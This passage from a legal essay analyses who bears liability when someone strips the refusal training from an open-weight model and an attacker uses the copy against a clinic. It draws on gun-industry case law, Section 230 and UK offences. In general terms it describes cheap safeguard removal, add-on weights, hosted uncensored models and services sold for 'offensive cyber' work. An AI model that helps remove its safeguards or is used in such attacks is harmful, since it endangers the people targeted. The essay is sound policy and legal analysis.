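D can also argue that there was a superseding cause, a later act by someone else that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. D can still accept that its release was a factual cause of the harm, since without it M would have had no copy to alter. Courts ask whether the later act was so independent or unexpected that the earlier party should no longer answer for the result. Deliberate crimes are strong candidates. D can point to two later acts, M's removal of the refusals and U's attack.

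But a crime does not always break the chain of causation. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, if conduct is negligent because someone else is likely to act in a certain way, that person's act does not relieve the negligent party of liability, even if it is a crime. For example, someone hired to lock a warehouse who leaves it open is not excused because a burglar committed the theft. Fuchsberg relied on a related doctrine, negligent entrustment, which covers a person who hands something dangerous to someone likely to misuse it. His classic example was an 1816 English case about a loaded gun given to a boy.

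V can make the same argument against D, which would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen U's attack. Developers train models to refuse because they expect people to ask for help with crimes, and they know that others remove the refusals. OpenAI acknowledged this risk when it released its own open-weight model.

Defenders of the modifier view reply that nearly every useful tool has foreseeable criminal uses, so foreseeability alone would make suppliers liable for any foreseeable crime committed with their tools. They also argue that entrustment cases concern a particular person whom the supplier had reason to distrust, whereas D offered the same file to everyone. Their best reply is that a foreseeable crime matters only if D was careless to begin with, so V has to identify what D should have done differently, such as using safeguards that were harder to remove or keeping the weights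 private. I expect the parties in a real case to argue mostly about this, and next about causation.

The view also has a problem with U's crime, which came after M's act as well as D's. If a deliberate crime always broke the chain of causation, neither M nor D would be liable, and V could claim only against U. To hold M liable, defenders of the view must rely on the rule about foreseeable crimes. That rule fits M well, because removing a model's refusals creates the risk that someone will use it for what it used to refuse. But if they apply the rule to M, they cannot say that U's crime automatically frees D from liability. They have to show that M's intervention frees D, or that D had taken reasonable care.

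### The shield Congress gave gun makers

Gun makers faced similar lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, so Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005. The act, codified in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, bars most civil suits against firearm makers and sellers over someone else's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun.

The Act's exceptions let a victim sue a seller for negligent entrustment. A victim can also sue a maker or seller who knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to recognise. Another exception covers defects in design or manufacture, but if a deliberate criminal act caused the gun to fire, that act counts as "the sole proximate cause" of the injury and the defect claim fails. *Product Defect Exception*, a guide by the gun-safety litigation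 group Everytown Law, explains that this exception therefore matters most when a gun goes off unintentionally. A U.S. Senate discussion draft of June 2026 would narrow the defect exception further, to products in lawful use.

If a clause like that covered AI, D would defeat V's design claim just by proving that U committed a crime, regardless of how easily the refusals could be removed.

Congress said in the Act that it was preventing a "maverick" judge or jury from expanding liability beyond anything legislatures had contemplated. By its own account, it was protecting existing law, so the Act doesn't show that gun makers were liable before 2005. But Congress did not trust the ordinary rules of causation to end these suits, and D would have to rely on those rules.

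The Act also protects gun makers and dealers who hold federal licences, which carry duties, but not a private person who converts a gun at home. In one respect this writes the modifier view into law, since it protects the original maker and not the converter. But gun makers work under a body of regulation that has no real equivalent for someone publishing model weights.

### *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*

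In 2021 Mexico sued seven American gun makers, mostly for negligence, over guns that traffickers bought from American dealers and delivered to drug cartels. The Act blocked a plain negligence claim, so Mexico argued that the makers had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales, which would count as knowingly breaking the law. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025).

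Justice Elena Kagan wrote that to aid and abet a crime, a person must take an active step to further it and must want it to succeed. Failing to prevent a crime is rarely enough, and an ordinary merchant is not an accomplice merely because he knows that some customers will misuse his goods. She compared two earlier cases. In one, a mail-order pharmacy was an accomplice. It sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 morphine tablets a month, when an average doctor needed no more than 400 weaker ones a year, and it gave him discounts and pressed him to buy more, even after the authorities warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. In the other, social-media companies knew that supporters of the terrorist group ISIS used their platforms and did too little to remove them, but the companies were not accomplices because they had treated ISIS like any other user.

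The gun makers resembled the social-media companies. They sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not shown that the makers knew which dealers were breaking the law. Mexico also complained that the makers had not made the guns' serial numbers harder for criminals to scrape off. Kagan held that this failure did not make them accomplices either.

The serial numbers are the closest thing in the case to refusal training, since a determined person can remove either protection. If V accused D of aiding U's crime, the ruling would probably defeat the claim, because D published one model for everybody and did nothing to encourage the attack. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* presents the decision as a rule for routine business activity in general, and nothing in Kagan's account of aiding and abetting limits it to guns.

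But V does not need to call D an accomplice. Mexico had to make that claim against the gun makers because the 2005 Act barred negligence claims. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) notes that the Court did not have to decide whether the makers had been negligent. Negligence requires only that D took too little care, so a developer could be innocent of aiding a crime and still owe V damages. The decision therefore supports the modifier view much less than its result suggests.

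### AI developers have no such shield yet

AI developers have no federal protection comparable to the gun makers'. The closest candidate is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. It covers only information from "another" provider, so it may not apply if a model's developer helped to create the model's answers. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, reported in April that nobody had yet seriously tested this point in a case about AI-generated text. When a radio host sued OpenAI over a false story ChatGPT produced, the company won under ordinary defamation law without invoking Section 230.

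In March 2026 the White House proposed something closer to the gun makers' shield, asking Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. In *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) compared the idea to the 2005 Act but called the whole framework a "wish list". The framework would also let states keep enforcing their general laws against AI developers, so it is unclear whether it would block an ordinary negligence suit like V's.

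Members of Congress have proposed different approaches. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under negotiation in September that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has floated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers.

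Even if Congress adopted the White House's wording, D might still be liable. Tran points out that the line between a developer's design and a third party's conduct is hard to draw for AI. V would argue that the claim concerns D's design, because D chose safeguards that were too easy to remove, while D would argue that it concerns what M and U did. The 2005 Act settles that argument for guns by treating the crime as the sole cause, but the White House proposal has no such clause.

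## The view that the original developer should answer

D controlled the release, though not what M and U did. V complains that D published a capable model whose refusals almost anyone could remove.

A careful version of this view holds a developer responsible only if removing the refusals was cheap, the developer knew or should have known that people would do it, and the developer had a reasonable way to avoid the danger. V could probably prove the first two without much trouble, with help from the twenty-cent experiment and OpenAI's own acknowledgement of the risk.

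D's lawyers would therefore focus mostly on the third condition. D could have tried to make the refusals harder to remove, left dangerous material out of the training text, or kept the weights private. Ramakrishnan thinks research on the first option has not yet succeeded, and the other two could have made the model less useful to people who meant no harm.

### When an altered product is still the maker's problem

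*Robinson*, the case about the hole in the safety gate, was decided under New York law. Four years later, New Jersey's highest court was stricter with manufacturers. Manuel Soler operated a die-casting machine, which injects molten metal into a two-part mould. Castmaster had built it to run one step at a time, with a button for each step and no safety gate. Soler's employer added a trip wire that restarted the machine automatically, and a gate to cut the power. When Soler reached in to free a jammed piece, the mould closed on his hand. The trial judge dismissed his case because the employer had created "an entirely different functional machine".

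Justice Handler's opinion in *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp* (1984) sent the case back for a jury to decide. He accepted that the employer might have made a "substantial modification", a change large enough to shift legal responsibility towards whoever made it. In his view, a change is substantial only if it affects how dangerous the product is to use. But even a substantial change does not always free the manufacturer from responsibility.

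Handler gave two reasons why Castmaster might still be liable. First, the machine may have been defective from the start. Soler's expert testified that it should have had a gate with an interlock, which cuts the power while someone's hands are inside, and that such devices were available at moderate cost. If that original defect contributed to the accident, Castmaster could be liable whatever the employer had changed. Second, a manufacturer can be responsible for an injury caused by a foreseeable alteration if it could have prevented the alteration or reduced the danger.

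That second reason is very close to V's argument. It doesn't help D that it had never heard of M, because the test is objective. Under the model jury instruction from New Jersey Courts, an alteration can be reasonably foreseeable even if the manufacturer did not foresee it. But *Soler* is weaker support for V than it first looks, because three of the seven justices agreed only with the result and the court did not find Castmaster liable. Castmaster also supplied no guard at all, whereas D trained its model to refuse.

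V would find it harder to win in New York, though *Robinson* has exceptions there. *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986) concerned a forklift with a removable overhead guard. A manufacturer can lose *Robinson*'s protection if it purposefully made the product usable without the safety feature, as Judge Abdus-Salaam summarised the rule in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014). D would say that it never meant anyone to use its model without refusals. That would be less convincing if D had also published a base version, a copy from before refusal training, as many open-weight developers do, because D couldn't easily claim that refusals were essential while also offering the model without them.

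*Hoover* concerned a post hole digger with a plastic shield over part of its rotating driveline. After about four years of heavy use, the shield was beyond repair, and the farmer who owned the machine removed it. He later lent the machine to a friend, and the exposed driveline caught the jacket of the friend's 16-year-old stepdaughter, Jessica Bowers, who lost an arm. A jury awarded her $8.8 million and assigned about two-thirds of the responsibility to the companies that made and sold the machine. The companies argued that the farmer's removal of the shield should have ended the case.

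Abdus-Salaam upheld the award. She reasoned that *Robinson* protects the maker of a safe product, and that the jury was entitled to find that this shield had never been good enough. The company that made the shield had frozen one and hit it once with a weight, and had pushed one sideways with 270 pounds of force. Nobody had tested how many times the shield could hit the ground before breaking, although an engineer had seen it touch the ground during field trials.

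V could use this against D. A developer that measures refusals only in the model it releases, and not in a fine-tuned copy, has skipped the most important test for an open-weight model. V's lawyer would want to know whether D tested a fine-tuned copy and, if so, what it found.

Judge Smith dissented. The farmer had ignored large printed warnings and would not spend $40 and half an hour on a new shield. Smith thought nobody would have hesitated to make the farmer pay if the farmer and the designer had been equally rich. V's lawyer is likewise interested in D partly because D has money, but that has no bearing on whether D was careless. Smith had a better point about the law. He argued that if *Robinson* protects only manufacturers who were not negligent, it does nothing, because those manufacturers would have won anyway.

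Abdus-Salaam replied that a manufacturer is not liable when someone destroys a sound safety feature, even if the destruction was foreseeable. So in New York, V would have to show that the model's refusals were inadequate at release. In New Jersey, it might be enough to show that D could have foreseen and prevented their removal.

*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) gives V one more argument in New York. A 17-year-old grocery worker caught his hand in a meat grinder whose guard had gone missing. The Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer can have a duty to warn about the danger of removing a guard even when *Robinson* defeats the design claim. A warning usually costs far less than a redesign, and manufacturers often know more than buyers do about how their products get altered.

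A warning from the original developer helps most when a business removes the refusals by accident, because the developer could easily have told it to test the fine-tuned model. A warning would not have stopped the modifier in the main example, who wanted the refusals gone.

### The lawsuits against Glock

The Glock cases are closer to V's than the factory cases are, because criminals do the converting rather than an employer who wanted to get work done. Glock makes semi-automatic pistols, which fire one shot for each pull of the trigger. Other people make a small part, usually called a Glock switch, that turns them into automatic weapons. Federal law already treats the switch as a machine gun, but several states and cities have sued Glock over the pistol's design.

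New Jersey alleges that a switch costs less than $20, can be installed in minutes and lets a Glock pistol fire up to 1,200 rounds a minute. Its complaint describes an April 2023 shooting at a Newark housing complex in which someone fired 28 rounds in just over a second and injured three people. Chicago's mayor said the city's police had recovered more than 1,300 converted Glocks as of 2024.

The plaintiffs also say that Glock has long known about the problem. Minnesota says the company knew by the late 1980s that switches worked in its pistols. New Jersey says police and government officials repeatedly asked for a new design, and that Glock had shown in Europe that it could produce one. Minnesota adds that Glock promoted its own automatic pistol on social media as "fun", although most of the audience could not legally buy it.

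Glock's answer is much like the case for holding M alone responsible. Glock says it sells a lawful pistol that civilians and police use and that is safe when it leaves the factory. The pistol becomes a machine gun only when a criminal fits an illegal part that Glock did not make. Glock argues that this crime breaks the chain of causation, and that the 2005 Act protecting gun makers bars the suits anyway.

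In the autumn of 2025 or shortly before, three judges refused to dismiss the cases. When deciding a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. In Minnesota, a claim survives if any evidence the plaintiff might produce could justify a remedy. None of the three found that Glock's pistols were defective or that a redesign would have worked.

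Judge Sande (2025) gave the fullest reasoning on causation in August, in the Minnesota ruling, *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. Under Minnesota law, a later act, even a crime, can be a superseding cause only if the original wrongdoer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Minnesota had alleged that Glock foresaw the conversions and knew about them. Sande concluded that, on the facts alleged, the criminals' conduct could not excuse the company.

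Sande similarly held that a jury could find Glock's design defective on the facts the state alleged. Minnesota courts weigh how likely and serious the harm is against the burden of an effective precaution, and manufacturers must consider unintended uses that are reasonably foreseeable. The state had alleged that conversion was easy and common, that the results were deadly, and that Glock could readily change the design. Sande also let the state argue that Glock should have warned the public, because in Minnesota the duty to warn can extend to improper use.

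If a court applied the same reasoning to D, V's claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss. V could allege that removing a model's safeguards is cheap and common, that D knew this, and that D had safer options.

The Chicago ruling offers less guidance on how a court would treat an AI developer's design choices. In September a Cook County judge let all of the city's claims go ahead against Glock, its Austrian parent and two gun shops. But the passage quoted in the city's press release, which Miller (2025) reprinted in *Judge refuses to dismiss lawsuit filed by Chicago against Glock, others*, is about the shootings and the harm they did to the public.

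New Jersey's ruling followed in October. In *Order Denying Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Adubato (2025) applied the state's rule that misuse does not protect a manufacturer if the misuse was "objectively foreseeable". The allegations that Glock knew how easily people could convert its pistols and refused to redesign them despite having workable alternatives were enough for the case to proceed. V's claim against D depends on nearly the same conditions.

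Adubato also had to consider the Supreme Court's decision four months earlier in Mexico's case against the gun makers. She concluded that it did not bar New Jersey's suit, because the state had accused Glock of deliberately designing its pistols to be easy to convert. This looks like the part of her ruling most open to challenge. Justice Kagan had held that gun makers did not become accomplices by failing to make serial numbers harder to remove, and failing to make pistols harder to convert is not obviously different. New Jersey will need good evidence that Glock wanted its pistols converted, whereas V's negligence claim would not require such proof.

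The Glock plaintiffs have some advantages that V lacks. As governments, they can bring claims for harm to the public at large. New Jersey sued under a gun-industry law that requires companies to use reasonable controls and, according to Glock, treats a company's conduct as a proximate cause of harm even when a criminal intervened. D is subject to no such law. Glock also had decades of new sales in which to change its design, while D published this model once. V could respond that if people had removed the safeguards from each of D's earlier models soon after its release, D knew what to expect from this one.

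### California's ban and Glock's redesign

In October 2025, without waiting for the courts, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1127, which barred licensed dealers from selling certain pistols starting in July 2026. The ban covers semi-automatic pistols with a particular internal design if a person can readily convert them by hand or with common household tools. Gun-rights groups, including the National Rifle Association, challenged it in federal court.

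AB 1127 uses a convertibility test much like those in older gun laws, but applies it to sales and doesn't penalize existing owners. This avoids Justice Thomas's worry in *VanDerStok* about making ordinary owners criminals. A similar law for AI would restrict the release of models whose safeguards are easy to remove, without punishing everyone who had already downloaded one.

Later that month Glock announced that it would discontinue many of its pistols and release a redesigned range. It presented this as a business decision, but the timing suggests that the law and the lawsuits influenced it.

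The redesign gives the plaintiffs only limited help. It shows that Glock could sell a different pistol in 2025, but not what the change would have cost in 2005 or how well the new design resists conversion. American courts also generally don't let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective or that its maker was negligent. Many do allow it as evidence that a safer design was feasible, if the defendant disputes that.

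The same rule would matter to D if its next model had refusals that were much harder to remove. V generally could not present that improvement as an admission that D had been careless before. But if D told the jury that nobody could have built better refusals, V could point to the new model, and the two sides would argue about whether the technique had been available earlier.

### What reasonable care asks of an open release

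Ramakrishnan argues that the ordinary duty to take reasonable care can include taking care not to help a criminal. He cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

However, judges sometimes decide that there is no duty because the activity is ordinary and useful. A car dealer knows that some customers will drive badly, but courts have held that dealers don't have to check whether buyers have valid licences. D would compare releasing the model to selling cars, while V would compare the model to anthrax. Neither comparison is very good, because a general-purpose model does far more good than a sample of anthrax, and a car dealer doesn't usually rely on a safety device that it knows customers can easily remove.

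Some people in the AI industry believe that developers should never be liable for misuse of a general-purpose model. Ramakrishnan calls this position "indefensible". But he doesn't try to settle how far liability for misuse should go, and he thinks judges may need to dismiss many such claims early so that the threat of lawsuits doesn't keep useful models off the market. His argument supports allowing V to sue more than it supports a ruling in V's favor.

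He also rejects strict liability, which would make the original developer pay even if it had been careful. One of his examples is a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Another is a university that obtains a model's weights to build a tool for diagnosing rare diseases, fine-tunes the model carelessly and harms a patient. He thinks it would be wrong to make the original developer pay in either case merely because it supplied the model.

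The university example could help D if the modifier were a competent business. But Ramakrishnan adds the condition that the developer had no reason to expect the university to be careless. D gave the weights to everybody, including people nobody would have trusted with them.

How much care D owed would depend on what its model could do. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can find weaknesses in simple code, one that can find them in sophisticated code, and one that can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself. Each calls for more caution and a stronger reason for release than the one before. V would want to show what D's model could do for someone with U's skills. D would need a good explanation for publishing the model if it ran most of the attack on the clinic for a beginner, but V's case would be weak if it only repeated what U could have found in a textbook.

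V would also have to say what D should have done instead. Ramakrishnan describes two alternatives to publishing the weights for everyone at once. In a structured release, the developer gives different people different levels of access. Trusted researchers might receive the weights, for example, while the public uses the model through an API. In a staged release, the developer widens access over time. Operators of important computer systems might get a powerful model first, so they can use it to find and fix weaknesses in those systems.

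A staged release might have protected the clinic if its software suppliers had used the extra time to fix the flaw that U exploited. D could reply that small clinics are often slow to install updates. It could also point out that limited access tends to favour well-known institutions, while much of the benefit of open weights goes to people without connections to them, including the organisations abroad that Gomes describes.

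D's best defence on the facts may be that its release changed little. Researchers call the danger a released model adds, beyond what people could already do without it, marginal risk. If several equally capable models were already available with their safeguards removed, U could have used one of those. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to become common, and thinks it may then often be right to publish even a model that is good at cyberattacks, because defenders could gain more from it than attackers.

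This defence deserves weight, but a court should want evidence that the other models were good enough to help U and that U would probably have found them. Otherwise every developer could excuse its release by pointing to everyone else's. The defence is weakest for the first developer to publish a model with a new and dangerous ability, because no other published model has that ability yet.

### Why giving a model away makes a difference in product law

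V might prefer to sue under product liability law, because some forms of it do not require proof of carelessness, though a court would have to accept that a model is a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot was a product. But that chatbot was a commercial service, whereas D published a file that anyone could download for free.

Ramakrishnan thinks much depends on why D published the model. Product law can cover a business that gives something away to promote its other sales. A company that publishes a model because it sells chips or computing services might therefore be a commercial distributor, although he considers the point unsettled. A developer with no commercial motive almost certainly would not be one. V might therefore have a product claim against one developer but not another, even if their models were equally dangerous.

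Courts could close this gap by extending product law to all open releases, but Ramakrishnan warns that this could make the wrong people liable. Product law generally applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, from the manufacturer to the shop. If it covered D's free release, it might also cover a free app that a hobbyist built on D's model without knowing about the defect. Courts could make exceptions for hobbyists, but each exception would make the law harder to predict.

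He also doubts that questions about design always suit AI models, because training produces a model's weights. V's real complaint may be that D did too little testing, or went ahead after a worrying result. Negligence lets a jury consider those decisions directly, and it applies whether or not D made any money.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues against the idea that developers who give their work away should be exempt from liability altogether. He traces the idea to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected hospitals, churches and other charities from lawsuits because of the good they did. Most American states abolished or limited the doctrine during the twentieth century. Choi argues that people who give away code or an AI model should still have to take due care, even if the gift is generous and very useful to the public.

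Choi seems right about this, and Ramakrishnan's view is closer to his than it might appear. Ramakrishnan gives great weight to the public benefits of AI models, but he uses them to decide how much care is reasonable and when a judge should limit the duty. A large benefit can justify D in taking a risk that would otherwise be careless, but it does not justify a blanket exemption for anyone who charges nothing.

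D's licence probably would not protect it from liability either. Under open licences, the developer often provides the model as is and accepts no liability. Such a term may bind M and U, who accepted the licence when they used the model, but V was a patient at a clinic and never agreed to it.

### Lawful uses of the model, with and without refusals

The main objection to holding D responsible is that both its model and the stripped version have many lawful uses. The comparison with Glock is weakest here. Private citizens can hardly ever lawfully own a converted Glock, so a design that prevents conversion takes almost nothing from law-abiding owners. But security teams like Hugging Face's have lawful uses for a model that does not refuse. If D had made its model's refusals impossible to remove, people with good reasons to remove them would have lost those uses.

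The law of negligence already takes this into account. When a court weighs the burden of a precaution, it can include the usefulness that the precaution would destroy. Handler used a similar standard in *Soler*, under which a product's usefulness has to outweigh its risk and the manufacturer has to reduce the risk as far as it can while keeping the product useful. Lawful uses therefore count in D's favour, but a court still has to ask whether D could have kept most of them at less risk.

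The original developer's responsibility will vary with the kind of harm. Hardly anyone who uses a model to answer customers' questions or write software needs it to have detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, so a developer loses little by leaving that knowledge out of the training text. Removing the model's refusals will not restore it. If a model with its safeguards removed helped someone make a biological weapon, and the developer had not tried to filter the training text, the case against the developer could be strong.

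Knowledge useful for cyberattacks is harder to remove, because what helps an attacker find a flaw also helps a programmer fix one. D could not have removed it all without making the model worse at ordinary programming. But D could have kept the weights private and offered a less restricted version to security researchers whose identity it had checked. That would have served many of the people who need such a model, though not those who must run it on their own machines or whose identity D could not check.

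V has one of the harder versions of the claim because the injury came from a cyberattack. In Minnesota or New Jersey, the claim would have a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. To win at trial, V would need to identify a precaution that was available when D released the model, would have kept the model useful for most people, and would probably have prevented the attack on the clinic.

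## The view that sellers of removal tools and hosts of stripped models should answer

V's lawyer could also look at the people between D and U. Someone may have written the tool M used, and H gave M's copy to anyone who asked for it. A possible reason to hold them responsible comes from weapons law, where Congress classified the part that converts an AR-15 to automatic fire as a machine gun, but not the ordinary rifle. A legislature could likewise regulate the tools that strip D's general-purpose model, or the stripped copies, without regulating the model itself.

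Under this view, businesses could keep fine-tuning open models, and D would not have to answer for what strangers do. A company or website is also usually easier to find than M or U.

The comparison is imperfect because a converted gun has hardly any lawful use, while no federal law forbids owning a stripped model. A tool that only removes refusals may therefore have many lawful users. A court or legislature has to consider what people can lawfully do with the result as well as what the tool was made for.

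### Four things a legislature could regulate

The first candidate is removal software, which strips the refusals from a model its user supplies. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular free tool of this kind, compares AI models to search engines, which criminals also use. He objects to a few large companies deciding what a model may discuss, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report. The same report quotes Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company and sees legitimate uses in cybersecurity research and in catching criminals. Those uses look substantial. A skilled person can also strip a model with ordinary fine-tuning software, which no sensible rule could ban because it is a general-purpose tool, more like a household drill.

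Someone can also distribute the change without the model, as a small file of add-on weights that a user loads together with the particular model it alters. Many such files are harmless, such as those that give a model a house style or a specialist vocabulary. A file that only removes refusals is probably the closest thing in AI to a Glock switch, since it does nothing alone and works only with certain models. But it has the same lawful uses as the stripped model it produces, which are many more than the switch has.

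A hosted stripped model needs no conversion, which matters for someone like U, who might not have managed the conversion or bothered to try. The convenience also helps security researchers.

A seller of paid access runs the stripped model and charges customers to use it. The lawful uses are the same as for a free removal tool, but the seller keeps the controls that come with any closed model, so it can serve a security firm without serving everybody. That makes the seller a better target for liability than the developer of a free tool, who may never learn who downloaded it.

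### Stripped models on Hugging Face

In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models stripped by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public. NCITE, a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha with support from the Department of Homeland Security, found that these models outnumbered those stripped by other methods. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July, using a slightly wider set of labels.

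An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found more uncensored models, over 11,000. It started from a small set of known examples and traced how models on platforms like Hugging Face were related, for instance through fine-tuning or shared training data. This method can find models whose uploaders never labelled them as uncensored, which probably explains much of the difference. All these figures count models rather than users, and several entries may be versions of the same model.

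Nobody has a good count of the users, because they run the models on their own computers. The evidence of misuse in Michigan Public's report is anecdotal. On one cybercrime forum, for example, a user who wanted AI help with scam calls was pointed to Weidmann's tool. The evidence about what the models will do is better. A commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a pilot test of how AI models respond to terrorist misuse. The test found almost no guardrails on the stripped models. In April, NCITE (2026) demonstrated stripped models live to members of Congress and their staff.

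Hugging Face's content policy could cover some of these uploads, because it prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it removed a stripped model whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". But Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still offered another stripped version of the same base model, which users could download after accepting some conditions. Other uploads were also advertised for offensive security work, and the creators of one claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

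The policy is hard to apply because "offensive" security work is often legal. Companies hire testers to break into their systems before criminals do. A label that attracts an attacker like U may also accurately describe the model to a professional. Still, a host that forbids models built for attacks but leaves up one advertised as a ransomware writer would struggle to convince a jury that it had enforced its policy.

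### A company that sells access

Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, sells access to stripped models. At the end of August 2026 it launched one based on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports the company's claim that the model will do "offensive cyber, red teaming, and agent testing" work that other models refuse. Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The company seems to be targeting developers who are tired of mainstream models refusing harmless security questions.

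These customers exist, as Hugging Face's own investigators found when commercial models refused to help them. But the pitch describes what customers want to do and doesn't show that the company checks who they are. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies could sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

An Abliteration spokesperson told Wright that its models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse material or self-harm. If U had attacked the clinic through such a service, V's lawyer could cite these limits, because a seller that blocks some uses can hardly say that it had no way to block others. The seller could fairly reply that an attack on a clinic may look much like an authorised security test. Checking that a customer has permission to test a particular system would be a reasonable precaution, and security firms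 should be able to prove that they have it.

### Britain's offence for image generators

Britain has already passed something like a conversion-part law for one kind of AI tool. Under section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, it will be an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation ..." sexual abuse images of children. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing will also be an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence could apply to removal software, add-on weights, a hosted model or paid access.

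Prosecutors do not have to prove that a possessor or supplier knew what the thing was. The accused has a defence if they can prove that they did not know and had no reason to suspect it, much like the defence for owners of convertible imitation firearms. Someone charged with making or adapting the thing cannot use that defence, but prosecutors would still have to show that it was made or adapted for the prohibited use.

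Other defences protect people who received one of these generators unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, and people working to prevent or investigate crime. The intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom have their own defences. According to the government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026, ministers can also authorise organisations to possess these generators for testing. A host commits no offence by storing a user's upload if it did not know what the file was when it arrived and removes the file promptly after finding out.

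The factsheet says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The offence targets offenders who adapt off-the-shelf models, some of whom sell the results to other offenders. Section 72 does not expressly exempt developers, but a general-purpose model is not made for the prohibited use. A harder case would be an image model that someone had stripped of every safeguard without mentioning children. Prosecutors would have to show that it was adapted for making abuse images, and the modifier could respond that the aim was to let it make any kind of image.

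The offence and the matching ones for Scotland and Northern Ireland were not in force when the Act became law. The official text still marked all three as prospective in late August 2026.

This law avoids the gap in the conversion-part argument because making the images is already a crime. A generator adapted to make them has no lawful use apart from policing and testing, whereas a model that will discuss malware has other lawful uses.

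A second offence in the same Act may be a better guide for tools with mixed uses. Since 29 June 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images of people. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the accused made or supplied the tool for that use. The accused has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the consent of the person depicted. The offence does not cover possession alone, and the maximum sentence is three years.

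A similar law for stripped models could protect a seller that checked its customers and watched for attacks. M uploaded the model for anyone to download and kept no control over it, so M would have trouble using that defence.

### From video recorders to Cox

American courts have considered tools with both lawful and unlawful uses mostly in copyright cases. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios tried to hold Sony responsible for people who used its video recorders to copy programmes illegally. The Supreme Court refused, because the recorders were "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. In 2005 it held the file-sharing company Grokster liable, because Grokster had encouraged infringement, including by marketing its software to users of Napster, a service known for pirated music.

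In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited this kind of liability to those two situations. A jury had awarded music companies $1 billion against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving subscribers after repeated reports that their accounts were downloading music illegally. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the award failed because knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. The provider must intend the infringement, which a plaintiff can show only by proving that the provider induced it or offered a service tailored to it.

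In V's case, this reasoning would protect most developers of removal tools and most hosts, because stripped models have substantial lawful uses. Marketing would matter a great deal, since a developer who recommended a tool to people planning attacks would resemble Grokster. Weidmann, who argues that a stripped model is simply an "answering machine", is closer to Sony.

But *Cox* is a copyright decision. Justice Thomas was reluctant to extend liability for other people's infringement partly because Congress usually creates such liability expressly. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had no good reason to rule out other established theories, such as aiding and abetting. V's negligence claim would not depend on anyone's intent. A judge might still use *Cox*'s reasoning when deciding whether a supplier of general-purpose tools owes a duty to strangers.

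### Why H may be the best-protected defendant

H can also rely on Section 230, which bars courts from treating a website as the "publisher or speaker" of its users' posts. Courts have usually read this broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the law protected AOL from liability for a user's false posts even though the victim had complained about them.

*Daniel v. Armslist* (2019), a gun case, is closer to V's. The daughter of a woman killed in a mass shooting sued a website that hosted gun advertisements, alleging that its design made illegal sales easy. The killer had found his gun there, although a court order prohibited him from having one. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that Section 230 barred the daughter's claims because they depended on what a user had posted.

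H would say that M's file is also information that someone else provided. No court seems to have decided whether model weights count as that kind of information, and V could argue that a file which writes attack code is more like a product than a post. Some courts have allowed claims about a website's own design to proceed. Under the existing cases, though, H has the stronger argument, at least if it only stored the file.

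Abliteration would find it harder to use Section 230. It altered the model and sells its answers, so it can't easily claim that all the information came from someone else. A tool's author has a similar difficulty, because the tool is the author's own work.

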